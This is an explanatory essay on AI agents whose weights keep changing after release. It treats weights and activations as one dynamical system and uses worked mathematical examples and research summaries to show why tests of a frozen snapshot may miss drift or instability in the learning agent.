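# AI agents that keep learning after release: weights and activations as one dynamical system, and the consequences for oversight

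## What it means for an agent's weights to change after release

Most AI models are released with fixed weights, the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts. These normally stay the same until the developer replaces the model with a new version. A learning agent is an AI system whose weights keep changing during use in response to what it encounters. Research on such agents is part of a wider field called continual learning. Learning agents are difficult to oversee because developers and outside testers examine a model before release, and after a month of use it is no longer the model they examined. To understand how far an agent has changed and whether anyone could have predicted the direction, some researchers have turned to dynamical systems theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how the state of a system changes over time.

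### From training to release

A coding assistant is a program that reads a programmer's request, looks through the project's files, runs commands and writes code. It is built around a language model, a neural network that predicts text. The network receives text as tokens (words or pieces of words in numerical form). Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights and passes the results to the next layer. These intermediate results are called activations, and the network computes them anew for every input. Its final output is a probability for each possible next token. The assistant picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The weights therefore contain whatever the assistant brings to every job, and what it has worked out about the current job is in the activations.

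Training sets the weights. The network starts with random ones, predicts the next token in a great deal of existing text, and gets a penalty, the loss, for each poor prediction. Gradient descent then works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it:

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ is all the weights, L is the loss, ∇L(θ) is the gradient (the list of slopes), and η is the step size. A learning rule is a procedure, like this one, that turns experience into changes in the weights.

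A model trained to imitate existing text can continue a program but may not be able to fix a bug. To teach it that skill, developers use reinforcement learning, which assigns a score, called the reward, and makes the actions that earned a high score more probable. Cursor's *Composer* describes how the company behind the Cursor code editor trained its own model this way before release. The developers gave the model the real product's search and editing tools and set it difficult problems in large codebases.

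Fine-tuning is any further training of a finished model. A bank might fine-tune a coding assistant on its own software. Often the bank would leave the original weights unchanged and train a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of extra weights added to them. The network then uses W + BA in place of a weight matrix W, where B and A are thin matrices with few entries. A 4,000 × 4,000 matrix W has 16 million entries, while the smallest possible adapter for it has 8,000. Removing the adapter restores the original model.

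An assistant can also take in new information without training, through its context window. The window is the text that the assistant can process at one time, including the request, the open files and the conversation so far. For Cursor's Composer 2.5, the limit is 200,000 tokens, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Text in the window affects the activations but not the weights, so the information is lost when the session ends. To carry information into the next session, developers add an external memory, such as a file of notes that the assistant writes to and later reads back into the window.

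A developer usually trains a model, freezes its weights, evaluates it, releases it and replaces it some months later, in that order. Thinking Machines Lab, a company that sells tools for customizing models, followed this order in November 2026 with a model of 594 billion weights. The company's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) explains that customers could use and fine-tune the model immediately on the company's own service, but that the company would publish the weights only after outside testers had finished their safety tests. Such testers work on a snapshot, a copy of the agent at one moment with learning switched off. Their tests are informative about an ordinary model because the released model has the same weights as the snapshot.

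### Four levels of adaptation

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, a 2026 position paper by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, has the most useful classification for judging how much of an agent has to change before the snapshot misleads. It sorts systems by what changes. Suppose a programmer tells the coding assistant, once, that the team stores all times in UTC.

| Level | What changes | How long the change lasts | What becomes of the correction |
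|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen system | Nothing | No time at all | The assistant may make the same mistake at the very next request |
| In-context learning (CL1) | The text in the context window | Until the session ends | The assistant can use UTC for the rest of the session |
| Storage-based learning (CL2) | Text in an external store | Across sessions | The assistant finds a note about UTC when it starts work the next day |
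| Parameter-based learning (CL3) | The weights | Across sessions | The assistant tends to write UTC with no note to remind it |

One product can combine several of these levels. The term "learning agent" covers only systems that learn in their weights, but at the two levels between it and the frozen system, past experience also alters present behaviour, so two copies of the same release come to behave differently when they work for different teams. Some of the problems that people fear from changing weights have already appeared in systems with fixed weights. Pacchiardi and colleagues point to research showing that language models become less accurate in long conversations and that users can gradually overcome their refusals.

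Changing the weights still differs from writing a note in two ways. A team lead can open the notes file and delete the line about UTC, but nobody can do that with a change spread over millions of weights. A note also has no effect until the assistant reads it, whereas the weights affect how the assistant processes every input, including inputs unrelated to the lesson.

### Four cases that are easy to confuse

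People use "continual learning" loosely, and products that carry the label can differ in everything that matters for testing.

The most familiar case is a new version every few months. Cursor, for example, released Composer 2 in March 2026 and Composer 2.5 later. Experience with the old version may well shape the new one, but people decide when to train, and they can test the result before anyone uses it. Pacchiardi and colleagues don't count new versions, or fine-tuning that a user starts by hand, as continual learning, because the system doesn't adapt by itself in either case.

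A developer can also frequently update one model whose weights all users share, as Cursor does with Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reports that Cursor turned users' reactions into rewards and shipped an improved model as often as every five hours, after checking each candidate for regressions. Whether Composer counts as a learning agent depends on the timescale. Over one afternoon, it is an ordinary frozen model that has passed its regression checks. At Cursor's pace, though, a month could bring more than 140 updates, each starting from the last, and a slow change could pass every check. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, imagines this on a larger scale, with a base model that changes every day based on millions of work sessions.

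If each user or company has separate weights, the number of models to test grows with the number of customers. Cost has so far been the obstacle to this, because a chip running a large model spends much of its time fetching weights from memory and can share each fetch only among requests that use the same weights. By Patel's rough estimate, a model built like DeepSeek V3 runs efficiently only when it is generating more than 2,400 texts at once. A large company might produce that much traffic, but a private copy for a single user could be a hundred or more times less efficient to run.

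Adapters make personal weights cheaper, since thousands of customers can share the large model and differ only in a small set of added weights. Founder Park's *Sutton、OpenAI 联创押注的持续学习，有中国团队带着模型进场了* (2026), a Chinese survey of the business, reports that the hosting company Fireworks AI can keep hundreds of adapters on one base model and choose among them for each request. It also cites a 2025 finding by John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines Lab, that adapters do as well as full fine-tuning in most training of already capable models. If that also holds for learning during use, personal weights need not be expensive. Patel expects that pooling what thousands of personal copies have learned into one model will be technically harder.

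Some research designs have layers whose weights change during a single input. These layers take a small learning step with each stretch of text the network reads, so their weights serve as its short-term memory. If the developer resets the weights when the input ends, nothing persists, and for oversight the system is close to one that learns in its context window, but if the developer keeps the changes, it becomes a learning agent in the full sense. The architecture is the same in both cases, so a tester has to know whether the weights are reset between sessions.

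### What is in use in late 2026

Long contexts and stored notes are common. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe memory features as already in wide use, and changes to the weights after release as a research topic. The main exception is the shared model that is updated frequently, such as Composer or Cursor's autocomplete. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe training the autocomplete on the suggestions that users accept and reject, from a service that handles over 400 million requests a day. In March, Cursor was still exploring tailoring Composer to single organizations. Outside language models, MVTec Software added a continual-learning feature to its factory vision software in June, so that users can adapt it when production conditions change (Automation World, *Deep Learning Software Upgrade*, 2026).

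In July 2026 the Chinese laboratory Mind Lab released Macaron V1, which it presents as built for continual learning. According to Founder Park, the model consists of a frozen base of 744 billion weights and four adapters of a billion weights each, for conversation, agent work, programming and user interfaces. Developers teach it something new by training and adding another adapter. This makes updates cheap and reversible, but people still decide when to train. According to the same survey, no team had yet completed the whole loop, in which a model acts, gathers experience, finds a usable signal in it and uses that signal to update its own weights.

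Little since then contradicts that judgement. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Beren Millidge, the technology chief of the AI developer Zyphra, told Patel in September that one reason superintelligence might not transform the world by 2036 is that continual learning could prove too hard to solve. Money is still going into the attempt. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, started the company Oak Lab in July to build very large agents that learn efficiently and continuously. A professor at Peking University has founded another company to build personal agents that continue to develop after release, according to DeepTech深科技's *北大助理教授创业押注实时RSI* (2026).

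Laboratory experiments have gone further than products. In November, Liu (2026, *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*) gave an open model with 27 billion weights access to those weights, its own graded answers and the tools to run itself. The model diagnosed its errors and edited the weights responsible, without gradient descent. One such edit raised its accuracy on unseen problems by 6.6 percentage points, and over eight consecutive sessions its accuracy only rose. In one family of models, only the largest improved, while the smaller ones either made no edit or damaged themselves. Cursor's engineers wrote the learning rule that updates Composer, whereas in Liu's experiment the model's own reasoning determines how its weights change, and those changes can alter that reasoning.

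NYU CDS's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) describes a similar approach in robotics. The robot's world model, a network that predicts the results of its actions, adapts during planning when the lighting or an object's weight differs from that in training.

### Why developers want it, and whether notes would do

Patel argues for learning in the weights by analogy with learning the saxophone. In his example, a student who has never played tries the instrument, writes down what she noticed and leaves. The next beginner reads the notes and tries in turn. Patel says that no notes would let the last student play well at the first attempt, however many students came before. An AI that writes notes to itself between sessions is in the same position, and he doubts that it could ever do a whole job as competently as a person.

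The analogy is persuasive for skills that are hard to describe. It is weaker for office work, because people already teach each other much of it in writing, and a language model starts with far more relevant training than a beginner has with a saxophone. Mind Lab makes a more practical argument, as relayed by Founder Park, that an agent must reread stored experience every time it uses it. As the notes pile up, they contradict one another and take more computation to process, and adding more can't give the model an ability it lacks. In 2023, Mind Lab's founder and two colleagues trained an agent on records of its past tasks instead of showing it examples each time, and the time per task fell from 9.0 to 2.7 seconds.

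Developers also have a commercial motive, which may prove stronger. Customers can now switch easily between coding assistants. Patel writes for the Dwarkesh Podcast that once an assistant has absorbed months of a company's habits, leaving it would be like dismissing an experienced employee and training a new one. He expects developers to subsidize customers who let the model learn from their sessions, and perhaps to withhold the best models from those who refuse. He also expects pressure to release models earlier, because a model can't learn from the public while it is used only internally.

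Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is less convinced that any of this is necessary. In February 2026 Patel pressed him on how a new employee becomes valuable over six months. Amodei replied that in programming the codebase already is the learned context, and that a model can read it into a million-token context window within seconds, according to a summary of the interview, *Dario Amodei — “We are near the end of the exponential”* (2026). Programming is a favourable example for him, though, because most of what a programmer needs to know about a project is in its files, and people in few other workplaces write down so much.

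The experimental evidence favours changing both the prompt and the weights. In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues observe that improving the prompt alone typically cannot match the gains from changing the weights. They therefore trained both at once, using the prompt as "fast" weights that absorb the details of a task so that the real, "slow" weights need to change less. On reasoning tasks, this combination needed as few as a third of the examples that reinforcement learning on the weights alone required, and it reached a higher final level of performance. The trained models' output probabilities also diverged up to 70% less from those of the original model. Mind Lab recommends a similar division, with facts kept in stored text, proven procedures in instruction files, and only recurring, stable habits in the weights. In a coding assistant built this way, the notes would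 influence what the weights learn, and the altered weights would influence which notes the assistant writes next.

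## Weights and activations as one system

When notes and weights influence each other in this way, we can't describe either one separately for long, but we can describe them together as a dynamical system. A dynamical system consists of a state (the numbers that describe how things stand now) and a rule that gives the next state. For a savings account that earns 2% a year, the state is the balance b, and the rule is b(t+1) = 1.02 b(t). The state has to include everything from the past that still affects what happens next. If the bank paid a bonus after five years without a withdrawal, the state would also need the date of the last withdrawal, because the balance alone would not determine next year's balance.

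### The joint state

A learning agent follows two rules at once:

h(t+1) = F(h(t), x(t), w(t))

w(t+1) = G(w(t), h(t), x(t), r(t))

Here t is the step number, h is the activations that the network carries from one step to the next, and w is the weights (θ in the formula for gradient descent). The input x is whatever arrives at that step, such as the next token of a file. The feedback r might be a failed test or a programmer's decision to delete a suggested line. F is the network's computation. G is the learning rule, which may go thousands of steps without changing the weights.

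F includes the weights because they determine what the network computes, and G includes the activations because learning rules use them. In gradient descent, the change to a layer's weights is the layer's error signal multiplied by its incoming activations, as Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues explain in *Nested Learning* (2025). A weight whose incoming activation is zero therefore does not change, however wrong the output was.

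These two equations still leave something out. Most training uses momentum, a running total of recent gradients that keeps the weights moving in the direction they have been going:

p ← βp + ∇L(w)

w ← w − ηp

Here p is the momentum and β is a number a little below 1. Suppose two copies of an assistant happen to have the same weights but different values of p, because different work led up to them. They would give the same answers in every test of a snapshot, and yet the next update, on the very same example, would move their weights to different places. A complete description therefore needs the joint state

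z(t) = (h(t), w(t), m(t), p(t))

where m is the stored memory and p now stands for all of the learning rule's own variables. A single rule moves everything: z(t+1) = Φ(z(t), x(t), r(t)). The input and the feedback stay outside the state because they come from the agent's surroundings.

A snapshot is the special case in which G leaves the weights unchanged, so that G(w, h, x, r) = w. The weights keep their starting value w₀, and the system reduces to h(t+1) = F(h(t), x(t), w₀). Evaluators who test a snapshot study this smaller system, where w₀ is a fixed setting, like the interest rate of the savings account, and no longer part of the state.

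### A difference of speed

Mathematically, weights and activations are both numbers that a rule updates, and they differ mainly in how quickly they change. Researchers have been making this distinction less sharp for nearly forty years.

In 1987 Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut gave each connection in a network two weights and added them together. Both weights learned by gradient descent, one faster than the other. In the early 1990s Jürgen Schmidhuber used a network whose output is a set of changes to a second network's weights. Ordinary training sets the first network's weights, called slow weights, and the first network then changes the second's fast weights with every input. In 2016 Jimmy Ba and colleagues combined fast and slow weights in recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time and pass activations from each step to the next.

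Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, lay out the simplest version of the mechanism. From each input, the slow network computes three short lists of numbers: a key k, a value v and a query q. The fast weights form a matrix M, and the network writes to it and reads from it as follows:

M ← M + v kᵀ

y = M q

The term v kᵀ is a table of every entry of v multiplied by every entry of k. Suppose M starts at zero and the network stores the value (2, 5) under the key (1, 0). The query (1, 0) then returns (2, 5), and the query (0, 1) returns (0, 0). The weights in M now hold something the network read a moment ago, as one would expect activations to do.

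Attention is the part of a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, that draws on earlier text. It keeps the key and value of every earlier token in a growing list of activations. For each new token, it compares the query with all the keys, converts the match scores into positive shares that add up to 1 (a step known as softmax), and adds up the values in those proportions. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) showed that a simplified "linear" form of attention is equivalent to a fast-weight network. This is easiest to see without the softmax. The output is then the sum of v(kᵀq) over all earlier tokens. Adding up the products v kᵀ first, to get the weight matrix M, and then multiplying by q gives the same output for every input. The programmer can therefore choose whether the computer stores the list of activations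 or the matrix of weights.

The equivalence does not extend to ordinary transformers, because they keep the softmax. It lets them pick a single item out of a very long list, and the original linear version performs much worse without it. A matrix of fixed size also fills up. If the keys have 100 entries, at most 100 of them can be at right angles to one another, and after that the stored values start to mix. Reusing a key causes trouble even sooner. If the network now stores (4, 1) under the same key (1, 0), the query returns the sum, (6, 6). Schlag and colleagues therefore replaced the additive rule with one that stores only the difference between the new value and what the matrix already returns for that key:

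M ← M + η (v − Mk) kᵀ

With η = 1, the query now returns (4, 1). This rule is one step of gradient descent on the squared error ½‖v − Mk‖², so the network applies a learning rule while processing its input.

A test-time-training layer carries information from token to token in the weights W of a small network f. In the design by Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, the layer takes a gradient step on W for each token and then outputs f's prediction. The paper therefore describes W, from the point of view of the larger network, as "merely a hidden state, not a parameter". The loss measures how well f can reconstruct one version of the token from another. Ordinary training determines the two versions beforehand, so that what f learns from a text is useful for continuing it. Sun and colleagues tested models with 125 million to 1.3 billion weights. With these layers,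 predictions kept improving as the text grew to 32,000 tokens, whereas Mamba, a popular recurrent network, stopped improving after 16,000.

The different kinds of layer look similar when written as rules for computing the next state. In the table, A and B are fixed weights, and σ is a function that limits the size of the result.

| Layer | What it carries forward | Change at each token | Cost per token |
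|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | A list of activations s | s ← σ(As + Bx) | Constant |
| Attention | Keys and values of all earlier tokens | One more key and value | Grows with the text |
| Fast weights | A matrix M | M ← M + v kᵀ | Constant |
| Test-time training | The weights W of a small network | W ← W − η∇ℓ(W; x) | Constant |

An extreme case appears in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025), which begins with a transformer that has no attention. This network can predict the next token only from the current one. If it takes a gradient step on its prediction error after every token, it acquires a memory of the earlier text, which can only be in its weights. The method is hard to apply to a whole language model because, according to *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026), full gradients through every adapted layer would take a lot of computation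 and would stop the model from processing a text in parallel chunks.

A network can also run a learning rule in its activations, and freezing its slow weights does not stop this kind of learning. Irie and Gershman work through a construction by Johannes von Oswald and colleagues, in which a fast-weight network receives pairs of inputs and correct answers. The slow weights make each key the input and each value the error of an initial guess. M then adds up error times input over all the pairs. Apart from its sign, this sum is exactly the gradient step for fitting a linear formula to the pairs.

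Behrouz and colleagues turn these examples into a general scheme. They sort a model's components by update frequency, the number of times each changes per data point. In an ordinary transformer, they put attention at infinity and the feed-forward layers, which hold much of the model's stored knowledge, at zero. Their own model, Hope, fills the gap with blocks that update at different intervals. The blocks that update more often adapt faster but retain less. They also illustrate how similar the two extremes are. Replacing a feed-forward layer with linear attention that starts from a trained matrix still gives an output of activations times a matrix, and the only difference is that the matrix now changes as the model reads the text.

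They conclude that there is no clear boundary between training time and test time. This is hard to dispute mathematically, but it does not show that the boundary is unimportant in practice. For oversight, how long a change lasts matters more than how quickly it happens. A tester needs only the text of one session to reproduce a matrix that resets between sessions, but would need the agent's whole history to reproduce one that never resets.

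### The fast-slow approximation

The joint state of a large model contains hundreds of billions of numbers, and working with all of them is rarely practical. If the weights move much more slowly than the activations, there is a shortcut. Write the learning rule as

w(t+1) = w(t) + ε g(w(t), h(t), x(t), r(t))

where ε is a small number and g gives the direction of the change. Now hold the weights fixed and let the activations run until their statistics settle. Average g over all the activations, inputs and feedback that occur at those weights, and call the result ḡ(w). Then move the weights a little in that direction and start again. The activations have dropped out of the equation for the weights:

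w(t+1) ≈ w(t) + ε ḡ(w(t))

For example, a single weight might move a fraction ε of the way towards a signal at every step, while the signal alternates between 1 and 0. The signal's average is 0.5, so the approximation puts the weight at 0.5. With ε = 0.01, the weight eventually alternates between about 0.4975 and 0.5025, so the approximation is close enough for most purposes. With ε = 0.5, it alternates between one third and two thirds, and predicting its value requires knowing which signal came last.

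Ordinary training meets the condition comfortably. Vanchurin (2025), in *Geometric Learning Dynamics*, distinguishes the time a signal takes to cross one layer, the time it takes to cross the whole network, and the time between changes of the weights. By his formulas, a network with 100 layers that learns from batches of 1,000 examples goes through 100,000 steps of activation for each step of learning. In the simplest case, the weights then slide down the average loss U with some random noise on top:

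dw/dt = −γ∇U(w) + noise

where γ sets the speed. Vanchurin's larger ambition is to derive quantum physics and biological evolution from learning, but one can use the equation without accepting any of that.

The approximation fails when the activations have no time to settle before the weights move, as in test-time-training layers, where Sun and colleagues compute gradients from updated weights every 16 tokens. It also fails when there is no single average to take. If the activations can settle into more than one pattern, or if the agent works on one project in March and another in April, the average direction depends on history as well as on the weights. The gap in speed can also close by itself. In the brain circuit simulated in *Theory of Coupled Neuronal-Synaptic Dynamics* (Clark and Abbott, 2024), strong enough learning in the connections slows the neurons down. Without further assumptions,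 the classical theorem behind the method limits the error only for on the order of 1/ε steps. That may be enough for a training run with a planned end, but it offers little assurance about an agent that keeps learning indefinitely.

### How activations change the speed of learning

In the approximation, activations affect the weights only through an average. Livi (2025), in *Time-Scale Coupling Between States and Parameters in Recurrent Neural Networks*, found a more specific influence: in gated recurrent networks, the activations help to determine how fast each unit learns. A unit is one entry in the list of activations. For every unit, the network computes a gate g, a number between 0 and 1, from the current input and activations. The gate decides how much of the unit's old value to replace:

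h(t+1) = (1 − g) h(t) + g × (newly computed value)

Gradient descent learns from an error by tracing it back through earlier steps, multiplying the error signal by a factor at each one. For a unit considered alone, and ignoring the gate's own response to the activations, this factor is 1 − g + ga, where g is the gate's value and a is the slope of the newly computed value with respect to the old one. If a is 0.5, a unit with a gate of 0.1 has a factor of 0.95 and keeps about 60% of the signal after ten steps, while a unit with a gate of 0.9 has a factor of 0.55 and keeps only about 0.25%. Even though the whole network has one learning rate, the low-gate unit's effective rate for events ten steps back is more than 200 times higher. Since the gates depend on the activations, so do the effective learning rates.

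Livi's own formula for unit i, with an event at step k and an error at step t, is

μᵢ*(t, k) = μ × gᵢ(k) × gᵢ(k+1) × … × gᵢ(t−1) + corrections

where μ is the learning rate that the engineer set. The corrections turn out to be large. Livi trained each type of network from 20 random starts, measured how the signal faded with distance, and worked out to what power one would have to raise the product of the gates to match it. The power would be 1 if the corrections were negligible. On a standard addition task it was about 2.15 for a network with one constant gate, and between 0.30 and 0.58 for networks whose gates depend on the activations. For gates close to zero, the bare product is misleading even about the direction of the effect, because it implies that almost nothing of the signal survives when in fact most of it does. Livi (2026), in *Toward a Dynamical Theory of Deep Learning*, begins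 instead with the product of the retained fractions, 1 − g, which gives the right answer in that case. The evidence that activations alter learning rates is therefore better than the evidence for any simple formula that says by how much.

In these networks, then, weights and activations affect each other. However, Livi derived the result only for gated recurrent networks and leaves the extension to transformers, where layers would take the place of time steps, to future work. Until someone does that, the effective learning rates above can't be used to predict how a language model would learn in use. A more basic dependence does hold for transformers, since gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its incoming activation.

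### What the joint description predicts

For ordinary models, describing weights and activations as one system adds nothing that an evaluator could use, and a sceptic could rightly object that it merely redescribes training. Weights and activations affect each other in every training run, but the fast-slow approximation describes the training well enough, and the equation for a snapshot describes the finished model. Engineers have managed for decades by studying the training process and the finished model separately.

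For a system that never stops learning, however, the joint description leads to predictions that the fast-slow approximation does not. Under the approximation, halving the learning rate ε only doubles the time the weights take to reach the same values, whereas in the joint system it can change which values they reach. An engineer could check this by giving two copies of an agent the same mix of work, with one copy learning at half the rate and running for twice as long. If the two end up with clearly different behaviour, averaging has failed. In the joint system, an agent can also be unstable while it learns even if a snapshot of it is stable, and nearly identical agents can drift apart at a rate that no test of a snapshot can measure.

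In a direct demonstration from physics, Mandal, Huang and colleagues (2024) simulated particles that learn to move in formation because the forces between them change with experience (*Learning dynamical behaviors in physical systems*). Normally an operator imposes a motion on the particles while the forces adapt, then freezes the forces and lets the particles move freely. The researchers describe training and use as two "slices" of one dynamical system, since each holds part of the state fixed. They also considered systems whose forces nobody can freeze, such as oil droplets whose chemistry stays active during use. Such a system keeps learning and may relax into an untrained state. In a model with two moving parts and no operator, the parts either came to rest or oscillated forever. The outcome depended on the starting values of both the parts and the forces, so neither set alone was enough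 to predict it.

The closest evidence about language models comes from an experiment in which Tiwari and colleagues trained the prompt and the weights together. Models trained this way learned a later task better than models trained through the weights alone. When the type of task kept changing, they continued to learn each new one, while models trained through the weights alone stalled. Training the prompt as well had a lasting effect on what the weights could learn next, which suggests that the prompt is more than a passing detail that one could average out.

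The force of the sceptic's objection to a joint description of a real product depends on what the product keeps. Many assistants discard their activations at the end of a session, and if the weights change only every few hours, a typical session ends before the next update. But an assistant's notes can last as long as a change to its weights, so the two don't differ enough in speed for the notes to be averaged away. For agents of this kind, the pairing to watch is probably weights and notes.

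## Why a snapshot can be stable when the learning agent is not

A system is stable if, after a small disturbance, it returns to its resting point, a state that the system's rule leaves unchanged. To test a snapshot for stability, one keeps the weights fixed, disturbs the activations and checks whether they return to their resting point. A learning agent can pass this test at every moment and still be unstable, because the test leaves out the effect of the activations on the weights. A system with one activation and one weight is enough to show how this happens.

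### One activation and one weight

Suppose an activation h feeds back into itself through a weight w and also receives a constant input u. Both change at every update:

next h = w h + u

next w = w + 0.01 h² − 0.1 (w − 0.5)

These are about the simplest versions of the joint state's two rules. The developer releases the agent with w = 0.5. The term 0.01 h² is a Hebbian learning rule, which strengthens a connection when the units at both ends are active together. Here the unit connects to itself, so the product of the two activities is h². The last term is an anchor, which pulls the weight back towards its released value by a tenth of the difference at each update.

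With learning off, h has a resting point at h = u/(1 − w), where h = wh + u. If something moves h a distance d from this point, the distance is wd after one step, w²d after two, and w³d after three, so it shrinks toward zero for any w between 0 and 1. In the released version, w = 1/2, so the distance halves at every step, whatever the input. A tester who tried a thousand values of u would see h settle at 2u every time.

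With learning on, w has to rest as well, and it does so only when the Hebbian term and the anchor cancel out, so that 0.01 h² = 0.1 (w − 0.5). Putting u/(1 − w) in place of h gives the condition for an equilibrium:

(w − 0.5)(1 − w)² = 0.1 u²

The left side is zero at w = 0.5 and w = 1. Its slope is (1 − w)(2 − 3w), so it peaks at w = 2/3, where it equals 1/6 × 1/9 = 1/54. If 0.1 u² is larger than 1/54, no weight between 0.5 and 1 satisfies the condition. The learning system therefore has a resting point in this range only if u is below about 0.43, a limit that does not apply to the snapshot.

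At u = 0.4 the right side is 0.016, and two weights satisfy the condition, w = 0.6 and w ≈ 0.744. An agent released with w = 0.5 drifts to w = 0.6 and stays there, with h = 1.0. The equilibrium near 0.744 is unstable, because a small disturbance there eventually grows by almost 6% per update. Yet a snapshot taken at exactly that point is stable, because with the weight fixed, any disturbance to h shrinks by about a quarter at each step.

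At u = 0.5, the learning agent has no equilibrium. In the table, it starts at h = 1.0, the released snapshot's equilibrium for this input.

| Update | Weight w | Activation h | Level at which a snapshot would settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.622 | 1.29 | 1.32 |
| 40 | 0.712 | 1.64 | 1.74 |
| 50 | 0.792 | 2.05 | 2.41 |
| 58 | 0.994 | 3.37 | 77 |
| 59 | 1.058 | 3.85 | None |

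The weight passes 1 at update 59, and every snapshot before then passes the stability test. From then on h grows without limit, reaching about 96 by update 65, because a larger weight raises h and a larger h raises the weight. The anchor pulls back only in proportion to the weight's distance from 0.5, while the Hebbian term grows with the square of h. Slowing learning by halving both the Hebbian rate (0.01) and the anchor strength (0.1) would only postpone the runaway, because the equilibrium condition depends only on their ratio. Doubling the anchor strength alone would raise the limit on u from 0.43 to 0.61.

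Tests of snapshots can still reveal the drift if they are repeated as the agent learns and measure the level at which h settles, not only whether it settles. By update 20, a snapshot settles 32% higher than at release. Recovery times also give a warning, since the time a disturbance takes to halve rises from one step at release to three steps at update 50 and 107 steps at update 58. Someone who knew the learning rule could have predicted the runaway at the start, using the fast-slow approximation. A tester who has only the released snapshot can do none of this, because it provides just one level and one recovery time, and no information about the learning rule.

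### Chaos that stops when learning stops

The activation in this example has no upper limit, so the instability makes it grow without bound. In many recurrent networks, a function such as tanh keeps each unit's output between −1 and 1. An unstable network of this kind may stay active forever without settling or repeating. Its activity is chaotic if two almost identical states move apart exponentially. The Lyapunov exponent is the average rate of this separation, and it is positive in chaos and negative when the states come together.

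Clark and Abbott, whose simulated brain circuit served earlier as an example of learning that slows neurons down, studied how chaos depends on learning. Their network has N units, and every unit connects to every other:

dhᵢ/dt = −hᵢ + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ tanh(hⱼ)

Wᵢⱼ = Jᵢⱼ + Aᵢⱼ

p dAᵢⱼ/dt = −Aᵢⱼ + (k/N) tanh(hᵢ) tanh(hⱼ)

In the first line, each unit's activation hᵢ fades unless the other units keep it going. The weight Wᵢⱼ from unit j to unit i has a fixed random part J and a learned part A. The learned part grows when the two units are active with the same sign. Otherwise it fades, because the term −Aᵢⱼ pulls the weight back to J, as the anchor did in the two-variable example.

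Three parameters control the behaviour. The first, g, sets how strongly the units drive one another before any learning, because the fixed random weights have a typical size of g/√N. The second, k, is the strength of learning. When k is negative, the rule reverses and joint activity weakens a connection. The third, p, is the time a learned change takes to fade divided by the time a single activation takes to fade. Clark and Abbott mostly used p = 2.5, so the weights were only slightly slower than the activations.

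Physicists have known since 1988 that without learning (k = 0), all activity dies out if g is below 1, and a large network is chaotic if g is above 1. Clark and Abbott used dynamical mean-field theory to find out what learning changes. This method replaces a very large network with one typical unit, driven by random noise whose statistics have to match the unit's own output. They checked the results against simulations of finite networks.

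In a network that is already chaotic, positive k slows the activity because the learned weights contain a fading record of the network's recent states and pull the network back towards those states. Slower activity leaves a stronger record, which slows the activity further. When k is negative, the learned weights push the network away from its recent states, so the activity speeds up and starts to oscillate.

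Below g = 1, strong learning can sustain chaos in a network that would otherwise be silent. Silence is still stable there, and a random start usually leads to it. To reach the chaotic state at g = 0.9, the researchers had to start with a chaotic network above g = 1 and then lower g. In finite networks the chaotic activity eventually collapsed, but its typical lifetime grew exponentially with the number of units. A tester who examined only the fixed weights J would find that every starting state leads to silence, whereas with learning on, the outcome depends on the network's earlier activity.

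Clark and Abbott stop the weight changes in three chaotic networks that share g = 2.25 and p = 2.5 but differ in the strength of learning, k. At k = 0.6 the chaos is nonfreezable, meaning that the activity remains chaotic and soon bears no trace of the state the network was in when the weight changes stopped. At k = 1.2 it is semifreezable, and the activity keeps fluctuating, but around that state. At k = 1.55 it is freezable, and the activations settle at a stable resting point close to that state. In all three networks, restarting the weight changes brings back the full chaos.

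The researchers first disturbed the activations of the frozen network at k = 1.55 and then held them all near zero for a while. Both times the activations returned to the same resting point, so the frozen network passed what amounts to a demanding stability test. An evaluator who froze this network at a thousand different moments would get a thousand stable snapshots, each with its own resting point, even though the system is chaotic whenever it runs normally. Comparing the resting points would help the evaluator, for the same reason that tracking the level of h helps in the two-variable example, but testing more snapshots for stability would not.

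Clark and Abbott also calculated which small disturbances of the joint system grow and which fade. When learning is strong, the ones that grow are slow and consist mainly of changes in the weights, while those that consist mainly of changes in the activations fade quickly. Stopping the weight changes therefore removes the unstable part of the system.

The frozen network's stability also depends on how the learned weights fit the fixed ones. In another simulation, the researchers froze the network and then shuffled the fixed weights J among the connections, leaving the learned part A unchanged. Shuffling preserved the statistics of J, but the resting point disappeared and the activations became chaotic. After learning had run for a while with the shuffled weights, freezing produced a stable resting point again. One therefore cannot judge the learned part of such a network separately from the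 network in which it formed.

Clark and Abbott treat freezable chaos chiefly as a possible mechanism for working memory, since a brain could store its current state by halting plasticity (changes in its connections). For evaluators, it is also a counterexample to the idea that a stable snapshot implies a stable agent. But it occurs in only part of the range. At k = 0.6 the snapshot is chaotic too, and an ordinary test would reveal the chaos.

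### Other networks and other learning rules

Fournier and Urbani (2023), in *Statistical physics of learning in high-dimensional chaotic systems*, tested whether the result depends on the details of one model. They used a more abstract system without the tanh function, in which random combinations of pairs of units drive each unit. Moderate Hebbian learning again reduced the chaos, and strong Hebbian learning froze it.

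The learning rule makes more difference. Du and Huang (2025), in *Synaptic plasticity alters the nature of chaos transition in neural networks*, compared three rules in the same random network, with weights that respond instantly to the activations. Under the Hebbian rule, once k exceeded about 0.8, chaos began at a value of g below 1, and the activity jumped to a high level. Under the other two rules, chaos still began at g = 1, and the activity grew gradually from there.

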